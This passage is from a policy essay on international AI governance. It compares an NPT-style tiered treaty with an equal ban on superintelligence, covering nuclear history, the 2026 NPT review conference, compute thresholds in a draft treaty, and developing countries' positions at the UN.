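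A leading state also has less to lose if a tiered treaty fails. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the tenth state to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first. A small state that broke a tiered treaty would be a minor problem for the United States, but if China secretly broke an equal ban, it could end up with superintelligence while the United States had none.

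Privileged states can avoid most inspections as well. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects lesser powers, and great powers have not accepted anything so invasive. They are even more reluctant to accept inspections of AI, because a cyber weapon loses much of its value once an opponent knows about it, while missiles remain just as useful after inspectors count them. Under NPT+, the leading AI states might only have to disclose things like their military doctrines.

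Keeping other states out is a separate benefit for the leading states. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) bases a theory of the NPT on this benefit, using a formal model, archives and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty had to be both a grand bargain, which most states joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and a cartel, which the superpowers forced on other states. Earlier scholars had treated these as competing explanations. Some states wanted nuclear weapons whatever others did, so the superpowers had to coerce them, which was feasible only because most states complied willingly. Acting together let the superpowers share the burden and kept either from taking advantage of the other's restraint.

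On this account, the superpowers colluded because nuclear allies had caused them trouble. France had become difficult inside NATO, and China had fallen out with Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this in a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017). He thinks the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated once they could destroy each other and needed to stabilise Europe. Until the early 1960s, the United States shared nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, within limits, even though this hurt its efforts against proliferation.

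If Coe and Vaynman are right, the United States and China may not collude until an ally or client with its own frontier AI has badly frightened one of them. If Nuti is right, they need to feel equally vulnerable, but American officials still describe their country as the clear leader. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) studied three cases of nuclear cooperation between great powers and found that cooperation was more likely when policymakers did not see relative gains as relevant, had long time horizons and could not easily hide cheating. The first condition is far easier to meet when the United States and China are dealing with terrorists or a small state than when they are limiting each other, which helps explain why their talks began with non-state actors.

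Leading states may enforce a tiered treaty badly even if they are willing to enforce it. When Pakistan was pursuing nuclear weapons, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected but would "set that aside for the time being". The United States needed Pakistan for other purposes. A leading AI state would be tempted to make the same exception for a friendly government that wanted its own frontier models.

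### Has a great power ever given up a weapon it needed?

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that leading states prefer tiers, and also that major powers have never clearly agreed to stop developing an important military technology unless they had a substitute for it. If they are right, history gives little reason to expect the United States and China to join an equal ban.

The major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, an equal ban on developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but they gave up little by doing so. Germs could spread back to the attacker's own side, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts judged that biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The ban even helped the great powers by denying weaker states a cheap weapon of mass destruction. They accepted a treaty without any verification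 because they did not think a violation would seriously endanger them.

That explains why they signed, but not why the Soviet Union, which had a vast nuclear arsenal, went on to violate the convention flagrantly. Some Soviet officials must have thought that biological weapons could do something nuclear weapons could not. So a substitute may be enough to get a state to sign a treaty but not to make it comply, which is a problem for any unverified AI treaty, whether equal or tiered.

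The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, fits the argument better. The United States accepted limits while missile defence barely worked, and withdrew once the technology began to look viable. The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to reconcile with the argument. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that their list of arms control treaties contains no precedent for verified limits that would constrain the major powers, yet their own table of governance models lists this convention as a precedent for international verification. The convention binds all five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, but they could rely on nuclear and conventional weapons instead, so the narrower claim still holds. Its weakness as a general rule is that a historian can nearly always find something that might have replaced a weapon a state gave up.

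Applied to AI, the argument favours a ban on superintelligence alone over one that also removes frontier AI. If both leading states kept their current AI systems and nuclear deterrents, each would still have substantial military power. These would substitute for superintelligence only while neither side built it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, so a rival could make a state's nuclear deterrent useless even if that state trusted it.

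### When would a leader prefer a ban?

A state that doesn't know whether it will win an AI race has reason to want rules that protect the losers. As it grows more confident of winning, it may want weaker rules or a closed club. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this point in words, and the calculation below illustrates it with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a leader compares permission to build superintelligence with an equal ban, and counts the ban as worth 0. If it builds, people lose control of the system with probability p, at a cost L. If they keep control, the leader wins the race with probability q and gains V. The expected value of building is

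(1 − p)qV − pL

and this is greater than 0 only if

p < qV / (qV + L)

With q = 0.6, V = 100 and L = 1,000, the limit is 60/1,060, or 5.7%. The leader prefers permission to build if it thinks the risk of losing control is below this limit, and a ban if it thinks the risk is higher.

This version assumes that coming second does a state no harm. If a rival's victory would leave the leader 100 worse off, the leader's expected gain falls from 60 to 20, because it has a 40% chance of losing 100. Its limit drops to 20/1,020, or 2.0%. A state that cannot race but would gain 5 from other countries' superintelligence, perhaps through cheaper medicines, has a limit of 5/1,005, or 0.5%.

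| State | Expected gain if people keep control | Prefers a ban if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leader that loses nothing if its rival wins | 60 | 5.7% |
| Leader that loses 100 if its rival wins | 20 | 2.0% |
| State that cannot race | 5 | 0.5% |
| Rival with a 40% chance of winning, and 100 to gain or lose | −20 | 0% |

States outside the race would want a ban at a much lower level of risk than the leader would. The runner-up would want one even if superintelligence were perfectly safe, because it expects to lose the race. If every state put the risk from superintelligence at 1%, only the leader would prefer to allow building it.

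A leading state would come to prefer a ban if it came to see the risk as greater or if its lead shrank. If losing to a rival would be as bad as winning would be good, a leader with only an even chance of winning has an expected gain of zero, so any risk, however small, makes it prefer a ban. A serious accident or a Chinese model that matched the best American one could move the United States towards a ban.

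The leader's position also depends on whether its rival stops too. The Center for American Progress quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the example, a leader that stops alone loses to its rival. If the rival would run the same risk of losing control anyway, the leader does better by building, however high the risk is. Bessent's remark is a reason to reject a pause by one country, but a leader who agrees with it could still want a ban that binds both.

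The terms of either treaty can change these limits. If a tiered treaty shared enough benefits to raise an outsider's gain from 5 to 20, the outsider would tolerate a risk of up to 2.0%, the same limit as the leader that fears its rival. The possibility of cheating makes a ban less attractive. If that leader expected a one in ten chance that its rival would break the ban and win, the ban would be worth −10 to it, and it would tolerate a risk of up to 2.9% before preferring a ban.

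The 10% chance of extinction that many experts give is above every limit in the table. Leaders who keep building may doubt those estimates, expect a much larger prize, or not trust their rivals to honour a ban. The example also favours builders by assuming that a loss of control is only ten times as bad as victory is good. If extinction is far worse than that, the limits are lower for every state that has something to gain.

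### Does AI fit the nuclear model?

All these advantages depend on the club's ability to keep other states out. The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that it could not do so in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology has one dominant military use and supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so restricting AI would affect far more of ordinary life. AI also has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few suppliers can withhold. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

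Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful strategically, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. A treaty on AI therefore has no natural threshold to set. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith raised a related objection with Mallaby, that civilian and military AI are much harder to tell apart than a civilian reactor and a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

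Their case is strongest against non-proliferation of AI in general. A treaty on superintelligence would cover much less. They concede that superintelligence could have an all-or-nothing effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. If the treaty limits training, it matters less that civilian and military uses are hard to separate, because a training run above the threshold breaks the rule whatever its purpose.

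Chip controls would also be harder to evade if China helped enforce them. Smuggling into China and Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips are problems for controls that the United States directs at China. If the two countries enforced the rules together, the agreement would cover those Chinese factories, and a third country would have to build its own supply chain or persuade one of the two to cheat. The current controls have some effect even without China's help. Mallaby, who argues that they have failed, concedes that they slow China "a bit".

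Cheaper training and openly released models are harder problems for a tiered treaty. Horowitz and Kahn describe export controls as a way to gain time, and on present evidence a tiered treaty could do about the same. As training gets cheaper, the club would have to keep lowering its threshold, just as the parties to an equal ban would. It would also need China to stop releasing its best models openly, which Mallaby admits would be a big change.

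How the club used that time would matter more than how firmly it kept others out. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation can be enough if the danger levels off, for example because developers learn to control a class of systems and gain little by going beyond it. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit their warheads because, once each was sure it could retaliate, one more warhead was worth little. If each advance in AI keeps bringing a large advantage, the members will keep taking risks, and a treaty that only limits the number of members will not make anyone safe.

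## Do states accept a treaty that gives others more rights?

A club of leading AI states could keep other states out much more easily if the others agreed to stay out. The NPT is the best evidence on whether they would agree, because it openly allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Nearly every state has joined it anyway. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 is still in legal dispute. Only South Sudan and three nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan, have never joined.

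It is odd for sovereign states to accept a treaty that gives others more rights, because they normally claim an equal right to security and self-defence, including the right to own weapons. Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states will tolerate unequal rules if the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis is a bargain in which most states forgo nuclear weapons and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to disarm. She expects the treaty to lose its legitimacy if the self-interest of the powerful becomes the only justification for the inequality.

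### Why nearly everyone joined

Most governments that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up weapons they did not want very much. Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk that nuclear weapons have little military or political value for the vast majority of members. They are expensive to build, and a neighbour may respond by building its own, so a state can be safer if its whole region abstains. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of their region. A government can resent the American arsenal and still want the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because that treaty restrains its neighbours.

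Alliances gave other states a substitute for their own nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Access to civilian reactors was another incentive, though the United States had been sharing them since the 1950s, before the treaty. Exporters later required buyers of sensitive goods to accept inspections, and states that sought weapons risked sanctions or air strikes.

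Far fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than officials had feared. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. He relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India and South Africa followed, South Africa later disarmed, and the other four never built any. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, including Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on McNamara's list.

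NTI credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The treaty alone probably deserves less credit. Several states with active weapons programmes stayed out in the early years, and Robichaud compares the young treaty to a white picket fence. India, Israel and Pakistan never accepted its limits, and North Korea left. The states that most wanted the bomb were therefore the least likely to be bound by the treaty, and some that joined might have gone without the bomb anyway. But *Between Power and Justice*, by the German political scientist Harald Müller, notes that the states that began and then ended nuclear weapons activities far outnumber the five nuclear-weapon states.

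### The charge of discrimination

India refused to sign the NPT and has long called it discriminatory. The treaty's cut-off date makes that charge hard to answer. China exploded its first device in 1964 and India in 1974, and the treaty puts them in different classes for that reason alone. The United States later agreed to civilian nuclear cooperation with India, although India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. This eased India's grievance but created a new one among members because, as Tannenwald observes, it suggested to them that a state could benefit from staying out.

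Many members have complaints of their own. Nuclear deterrence protects nuclear-armed states and their allies, while everyone else has to rely on law and morality. The UN Security Council acts against proliferation, but no comparable institution monitors disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected proposals to create one.

The other parties had their best chance to press these complaints in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended. Egypt, Syria and other Arab states refused to agree to a permanent extension unless Israel joined and opened its nuclear facilities to inspection. They settled for a resolution calling on every state in the Middle East to join. The conference also adopted a document that, for the first time, made eliminating all nuclear weapons an explicit goal. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, later wrote that non-proliferation had little hope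 in a world of "nuclear apartheid". But when the non-nuclear states agreed to make the treaty permanent, they gave up the chance to demand concessions at each renewal.

They soon had reason to regret this. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states agreed to thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, but at the 2005 review conference the United States and others refused to acknowledge any obligation to take them.

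The two sides also disagree about what the original promise meant. At a Carnegie Endowment (2012) event, Müller said that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wants a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, without conditions that could become excuses for delay. The nuclear-weapon states think that disarmament depends on circumstances nobody can schedule. Article VI sets no timetable and lists no conditions, so each side can find some support in it.

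### What happened in 2026

The NPT review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed final document. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames a single regional dispute each time and argues that the conferences should not focus on such disputes. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the three disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on what to write about Iran.

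The treaty's inequality played a larger part in these disputes than the word "regional" suggests. The 2015 proposal grew out of a concession that Arab states had obtained when they agreed to extend the treaty permanently in 1995. Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for economic and security assistance. Iran complained in 2026 that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked its internationally inspected nuclear facilities.

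The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft up for adoption because he knew it lacked consensus. The United States insisted on a line saying Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The American delegate called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator" that was withholding access and information from inspectors, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

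Even if Iran and the United States had reached a compromise, the document would have offered the non-nuclear states very little. The five nuclear-weapon states argued bitterly about one another's arsenals, but together they removed specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version no longer criticised the expansion and modernisation of arsenals or called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which had expired in February. It also dropped the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not allow the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The United States was ready to accept this version, and Russia regretted that Viet had not put it to the conference.

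The other states did win one argument. The United States had tried to remove language supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests, but the language stayed in the draft. The draft would also have given them a formal discussion of the five powers' national reports at the next review conference, in 2031. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that non-nuclear states had shown far more flexibility than the nuclear ones.

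### Does unfairness change what states do?

Some conservative critics of arms control think these grievances make little difference. They argue that states decide whether to build nuclear weapons based on security and that complaints about unfairness are a cynical excuse. Tannenwald replies that states with no interest in the bomb make the same complaints. That is good evidence that the complaints are sincere, but it does not show that unfairness makes any state leave the treaty.

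Iran could become a test case. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate there in November. In *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, had urged the authorities to consider leaving the treaty and to build up the necessary deterrent. The Assembly cited repeated threats against Iran's nuclear facilities, which fits the critics' account, but also said Iran could no longer put its hopes in the responsible international bodies.

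Unfairness has had a clearer effect on attempts to strengthen the NPT. Tannenwald describes a review conference at which non-aligned states refused stricter inspections that would have applied mainly to them. About 140 states have voluntarily accepted tougher inspection rules, but some fifty parties have not. The NPT can survive this because the basic ingredients of a bomb do not change. An AI treaty that kept lowering its training compute thresholds would repeatedly need new concessions from the lower tier.

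### Four tests of a legitimate rule

In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the legal scholar Thomas Franck treats fairness as a mixture of legitimacy, which comes from making and applying a rule by the right process, and distributive justice, which concerns who gets what. A complaint that a treaty is unfair can be about either. International law has few ways to compel obedience, so it depends heavily on states regarding its rules as legitimate. The right process starts from the idea that states are equal and that only their consent can limit their sovereignty.

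The NPT meets that standard fairly well, since every party consented to its lower or higher rank. But if Coe and Vaynman are right that the superpowers coerced some states into joining, some parties consented less freely than others.

Franck gives four indicators of whether states will see a rule as legitimate. The first is determinacy, which means that the rule is clear about what it requires. His example is the outer limit of a country's continental shelf. A 1958 convention let the limit extend as far as anyone could exploit the seabed, so the limit moved as technology improved, while a 1982 convention defined it by distances and depths. A ban on "superintelligence" that doesn't define the term resembles the 1958 rule, and a training compute threshold resembles the 1982 one. The NPT is clear about what the lower tier must do but vague about the upper tier's obligations, and a tiered AI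 treaty could easily repeat that imbalance.

Another indicator is coherence, which requires a rule to treat like cases alike and to justify any distinctions by a general principle. Franck imagines forgiving the debts of countries whose names begin with the letters A to M. Nobody would accept that, but trade rules that favour poorer countries can be coherent because poverty is a general reason for different treatment. A cut-off date for frontier AI would be more like the alphabetical rule, because it would distinguish states by who developed the technology first. The leaders would insist on it for that reason, but it would give other states no reason to accept it. Certification would be easier to defend, provided any state could apply and independent inspectors tested everyone's safety the same way.

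The central rule of an equal ban passes this test, but its institutions may not. Scher and colleagues would need to justify why their draft gives a veto only to the United States and China. Their argument from geopolitical realities might persuade governments to sign, but Tannenwald expects reasons of this kind to become less persuasive over time.

Symbolic validation, another of Franck's four indicators, comes from ritual, pedigree and age. He compares old rules, even unjust ones, to the beams of an old house, which people hesitate to remove in case the house falls down. This may help explain why so many states defend the NPT while complaining about it. A new AI treaty of either kind would lack this protection. The last indicator, adherence, is whether a rule follows the community's accepted procedures for making rules. A ban that the United States and China wrote alone and presented to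 everyone else could do as badly on adherence as a tiered treaty.

Equal prohibitions would not end every argument about distribution either. In a column for the Hiroshima Report (2013), Müller points out that states argue over sharing peaceful technology under all the treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Developing countries argue about how much help they should get and whether it should depend on need or the market. They also object to their exclusion from the exporters' clubs that set the rules of trade. Under the NPT, states also argue about the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

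### Why would a state without frontier AI join?

A neighbour's restraint would protect a state less under a tiered AI treaty than under the NPT. If the main danger is that someone loses control of superintelligence, Argentina has more to fear from a laboratory in California than from one in Brazil, and the treaty would let the Californian laboratory continue. Fewer builders would still mean less risk. Suppose each state that builds superintelligence independently runs a 5% risk of a global disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, with five builders and 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, with two. A tiered treaty that stopped three of the five would therefore make every state safer, including the three, but it would leave in place a risk that an effective equal ban would remove. Most states could not build superintelligence, so their own abstention would not change these figures.

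Access to technology would be a stronger inducement, but only if the leaders could otherwise withhold it. Companies already sell the use of their models abroad, and a government will not give up much for something its citizens can buy. It might give up more for guaranteed access that the leaders could not cut off in a quarrel. The history of the NPT gives governments a reason to read such guarantees carefully. Article IV recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but the United States has pressed some parties not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, because both can also supply material for bombs. The United Arab Emirates agreed. South Korean leaders thought it deeply unfair that Washington let Japan and European allies enrich and reprocess but asked South Korea to abstain. Training frontier AI could come to be treated the same way, with some allies allowed to do it and others told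 to pay for access to the resulting models.

Security guarantees would work against some dangers. The United States could promise to help an ally repel AI-assisted cyberattacks, much as it promises nuclear protection, but it could not promise to protect anyone from a system that its own companies had lost control of. States outside its alliances would not get even the promise of help against cyberattacks.

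Of the reasons states accepted the NPT, pressure might be the one that applies best to an AI treaty, since the United States already controls the supply of advanced chips. Pressure can make a state comply without convincing it that the rules are fair. It would also have to be stronger than it was for the NPT, because governments that saw little use for a bomb see many uses for AI. And no disaster has yet shown governments the danger of superintelligence the way Hiroshima showed them the danger of nuclear weapons.

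### Would anyone believe that the top tier will stop?

A tiered treaty could promise that the leading AI states would eventually accept the same limits as everyone else. Diplomats would judge that promise partly by how the nuclear-weapon states have carried out Article VI of the NPT. Those states can point to deep cuts in the American and Russian arsenals after the Cold War, so Article VI was not completely empty. But the thirteen steps and the 2026 draft show how easily they can withdraw or weaken a commitment that has no deadline. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* argues that the NPT's legitimacy depends on each group matching the other's concessions with measurable progress. Baldus and Müller think that the major powers would first have to cooperate to resolve their own power struggles, which no promise to the lower tier can guarantee.

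The AI promise would be harder to trust than the nuclear one in one respect. The nuclear-weapon states have put off disarmament for more than half a century, but the other parties can still meet every few years to demand it. If a leading AI state broke its promise by building superintelligence, it might gain so much power, or lose control of the system so completely, that nobody could reverse what it had done.

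Negotiators could make the promise more believable by setting a date or a capability at which the leaders must stop, and by sending inspectors into the leaders' data centres from the first day. They could also avoid the bargain of 1995 by letting the treaty expire unless the lower tier voted to renew it. That vote would give real bargaining power only to states that could build frontier AI themselves or withhold something the leaders need, as the Netherlands could with ASML's lithography machines. Most lower-tier states could do neither, so the leaders would have little reason to care if they threatened to leave.

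## Is an equal ban fair to states without frontier AI?

Non-nuclear states have complained for half a century that the NPT lets some parties do what it forbids to others. An equal ban would remove that complaint because it would hold every party to the same rule. But a rule can be the same for everyone and still treat some people much worse. The novelist Anatole France mocked the "majestic equality" of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, when only the poor need to.

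A ban on superintelligence would affect countries unequally. The United States and China would give up the most, but other countries might have to stop at a lower level of AI than those two had already reached. In Franck's terms, equal rules help make a treaty legitimate, while its unequal effects are a matter of distributive justice.

### The frozen gap

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create such a gap, because its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP applies only to new training. They count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. If Kenya wanted to train a national model after the treaty took effect, it could lawfully use only a quarter of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, or a fifth of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. It would also need American and Chinese consent. American and Chinese companies would face the same limit on new models, but they would already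 have their old ones.

The draft could also preserve the current gap in hardware between countries. It presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, so Kenya could buy some. But any transfer of chipmaking machines needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips at a level that lets owners replace old chips and expand modestly. If most new chips went to replace old ones, countries with few chips would struggle to get many more.

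The leading states would also have the advantage of trained staff. The treaty would bar parties from teaching or publishing prohibited research, so engineers in California and Hangzhou would know things that a university in Nairobi could not lawfully teach its students. Inspections might also be lighter at facilities that matter for national security, and the leading states probably have most of those. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might find this unfair, which could weaken the agreement.

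### What newcomers could still use

The example overstates Kenya's loss, because DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of both models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. A Kenyan hospital could still run DeepSeek-R1 on its own computers the day after the treaty took effect.

Kenyans could also adapt it. The draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each weight in use, and DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights at a time. The allowance would therefore cover

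10^23 / (6 × 3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 4.5 × 10^11 tokens

or about 450 billion, which is probably far more text than exists online in Swahili. The first 45 billion would need no approval, because they would keep the run below 10^22 FLOP.

Newer open models would also remain available under the treaty. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, uses 32 billion weights at a time and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Kenya could not lawfully train a model on that scale under the draft, but it could download this one. If Mallaby is right that China is only about six months behind the United States, and Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, the best open models may also be only about six months behind the ones American companies keep private.

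Better methods would close part of the gap as well. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, closing a fourfold gap takes about 15 months. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so a newcomer using late-2026 methods could probably train an equally good model within the 10^24 limit, if the treaty's technical body had approved those methods. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be much harder to match, because the treaty would restrict the research that closes such gaps.

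A six-month gap in AI is usually a minor problem because it lasts only six months. A ban could make it last for decades, but would also stop it from growing. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reed (2026) that a few months' lead in research may hardly matter when a new product takes two years to reach the market. But he expects the lead to compound as AI speeds up research and manufacturing, with each round of improvement starting a little earlier in the leading country. A ban would prevent much of that acceleration.

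The frozen gap comes from the draft's safety margin. A treaty that banned only superintelligence would let Kenya train anything the leaders have trained so far. Under the draft, any increase in the ceiling that helped newcomers catch up would also reduce the margin.

Negotiators could instead make the leaders retire every model above the ceiling. Everyone would then lose useful systems, and copies of the downloadable ones would remain in circulation anyway. Negotiators could also require companies to sell access to their closed models on the same terms everywhere, which would narrow the gap in AI use between countries but leave other countries dependent on foreign suppliers.

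### Who bears the risk?

There is also a strong argument that an equal ban would help these states most. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If an American company lost control of a superintelligence, Kenyans would be in as much danger as Americans, but they could not vote for the government that regulates the company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes this weakness in its definition of an AI middle power. Such a state hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model's development and can only influence how companies use the model and what they must demonstrate about it.

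These states are also unlikely to win the race. Leicht estimates that a group of rich democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model, and that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion. They would also need some three million of Nvidia's advanced chips. Washington could block those purchases and withhold the American coding agents that AI laboratories now use for much of their work. Leicht thinks the rich democracies could afford the project but probably won't attempt it. Kenya or Bangladesh could not come close to affording it alone. He thinks that, by default, countries without frontier models will get all of the risk from AI and very little of the benefit.

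Even a superintelligence that its makers could control might leave other states worse off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Other states, which now answer to no higher authority, would then answer to the winner. *The perpetual technological cage* adds that whoever builds superintelligence first will stop others from following, as the first nuclear powers tried to do. If so, latecomers would lose their chance to build it even without a ban.

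Without a treaty, the gap may well grow. In July a UN scientific panel warned that AI could worsen global inequality, as The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026) reported. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), written from the perspective of developing countries, likewise predicts that advanced AI will send rich and poor countries along very different paths. A frozen gap should therefore be compared with the gap developing countries would otherwise face in ten years.

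These arguments depend on how likely a disaster is and how much a state could gain by catching up. The hypothetical numbers used earlier (a loss of 1,000 if people lose control, a gain of 100 for the winner and 5 for a bystander) can be extended to a state that is behind but might catch up. If c is its chance of doing so, its expected gain when people keep control is

G = 100c + 5(1 − c)

and it prefers a ban if the risk of losing control is above G / (G + 1,000). In the last column of the table, the winner dominates other states, so another country's success costs the state 20 instead of bringing it 5.

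| Chance of catching up | Prefers a ban above this risk, if it gains 5 when another state wins | Prefers a ban above this risk, if it loses 20 when another state wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 3.8% |

A state would reject a ban only if it thought the risk was small, and in most cases very small. Even with a 50% chance of catching up, which is far too optimistic for nearly every country, a state would reject the ban only if it put the risk below 5%.

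*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe when a state races, which is above every limit in the table. It treats an uncontrolled superintelligence as a harm to everyone, though its model includes only two rival superpowers. A state outside the race would suffer the same harm but have no way to influence the race.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes much further, arguing in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* that superintelligence would be global suicide, so no country that understood this would want to catch up. It suggests that people who expect defectors are picturing a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. At those odds, a state in the example with an even chance of catching up would be almost exactly indifferent.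 A government that thought the risk was one in a thousand would see the ban mainly as a lost opportunity.

The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Latecomers who complain that the gap would be frozen want the AI that others already have, for hospitals, schools and industry, while the argument that a ban protects them concerns systems nobody has built yet. A state could consistently want superintelligence banned and the limit on ordinary models raised. Even a state that prefers the draft to an unrestricted race can fairly object to the terms, since a bargain that helps everyone may help some parties far too little.

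### What do these states ask for?

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations raised AI at the United Nations in September 2026, up from five in 2022 (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes statements from eleven countries. None of the quoted passages endorses a ban on superintelligence or rejects one by name, so they are only indirect evidence of how these countries would vote.

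Pakistan came closest to addressing the question when its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies. A year earlier, Pakistan's defence minister had told the Security Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or a "technological monopoly", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). A tiered treaty would be gatekeeping almost by definition. An equal ban might avoid that charge if its ceiling was high enough, but Pakistan could reasonably make the same complaint about a draft in which two countries approve everyone else's training runs.

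India would probably object to a low ceiling. In September 2025 its delegate called for the benefits of AI to be accessible to all (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). A year later its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its AI ecosystem by developing its own models. His position is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but hard to reconcile with a rule that lets India train only models smaller than ones already in use elsewhere. Some richer countries hold similar views. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

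Other governments seem to doubt that the risk justifies much restriction. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and listed what AI could do for health, farming and education. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate preemptively. A ban on superintelligence would regulate something that doesn't exist yet, so Argentina's stated policy is the hardest of these to fit with either design.

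African and Caribbean leaders asked above all for a say in the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wants "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards written by others. Congo and South Africa both mentioned the minerals they supply, such as Congo's cobalt, which give them a little leverage. Scher and colleagues would let each party send a representative to the division that classifies forbidden research. That role is small compared with the two vetoes on the Executive Council, so their draft would disappoint Mottley even if it let Barbados train any model it liked.

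### How have equal bans compensated poorer parties?

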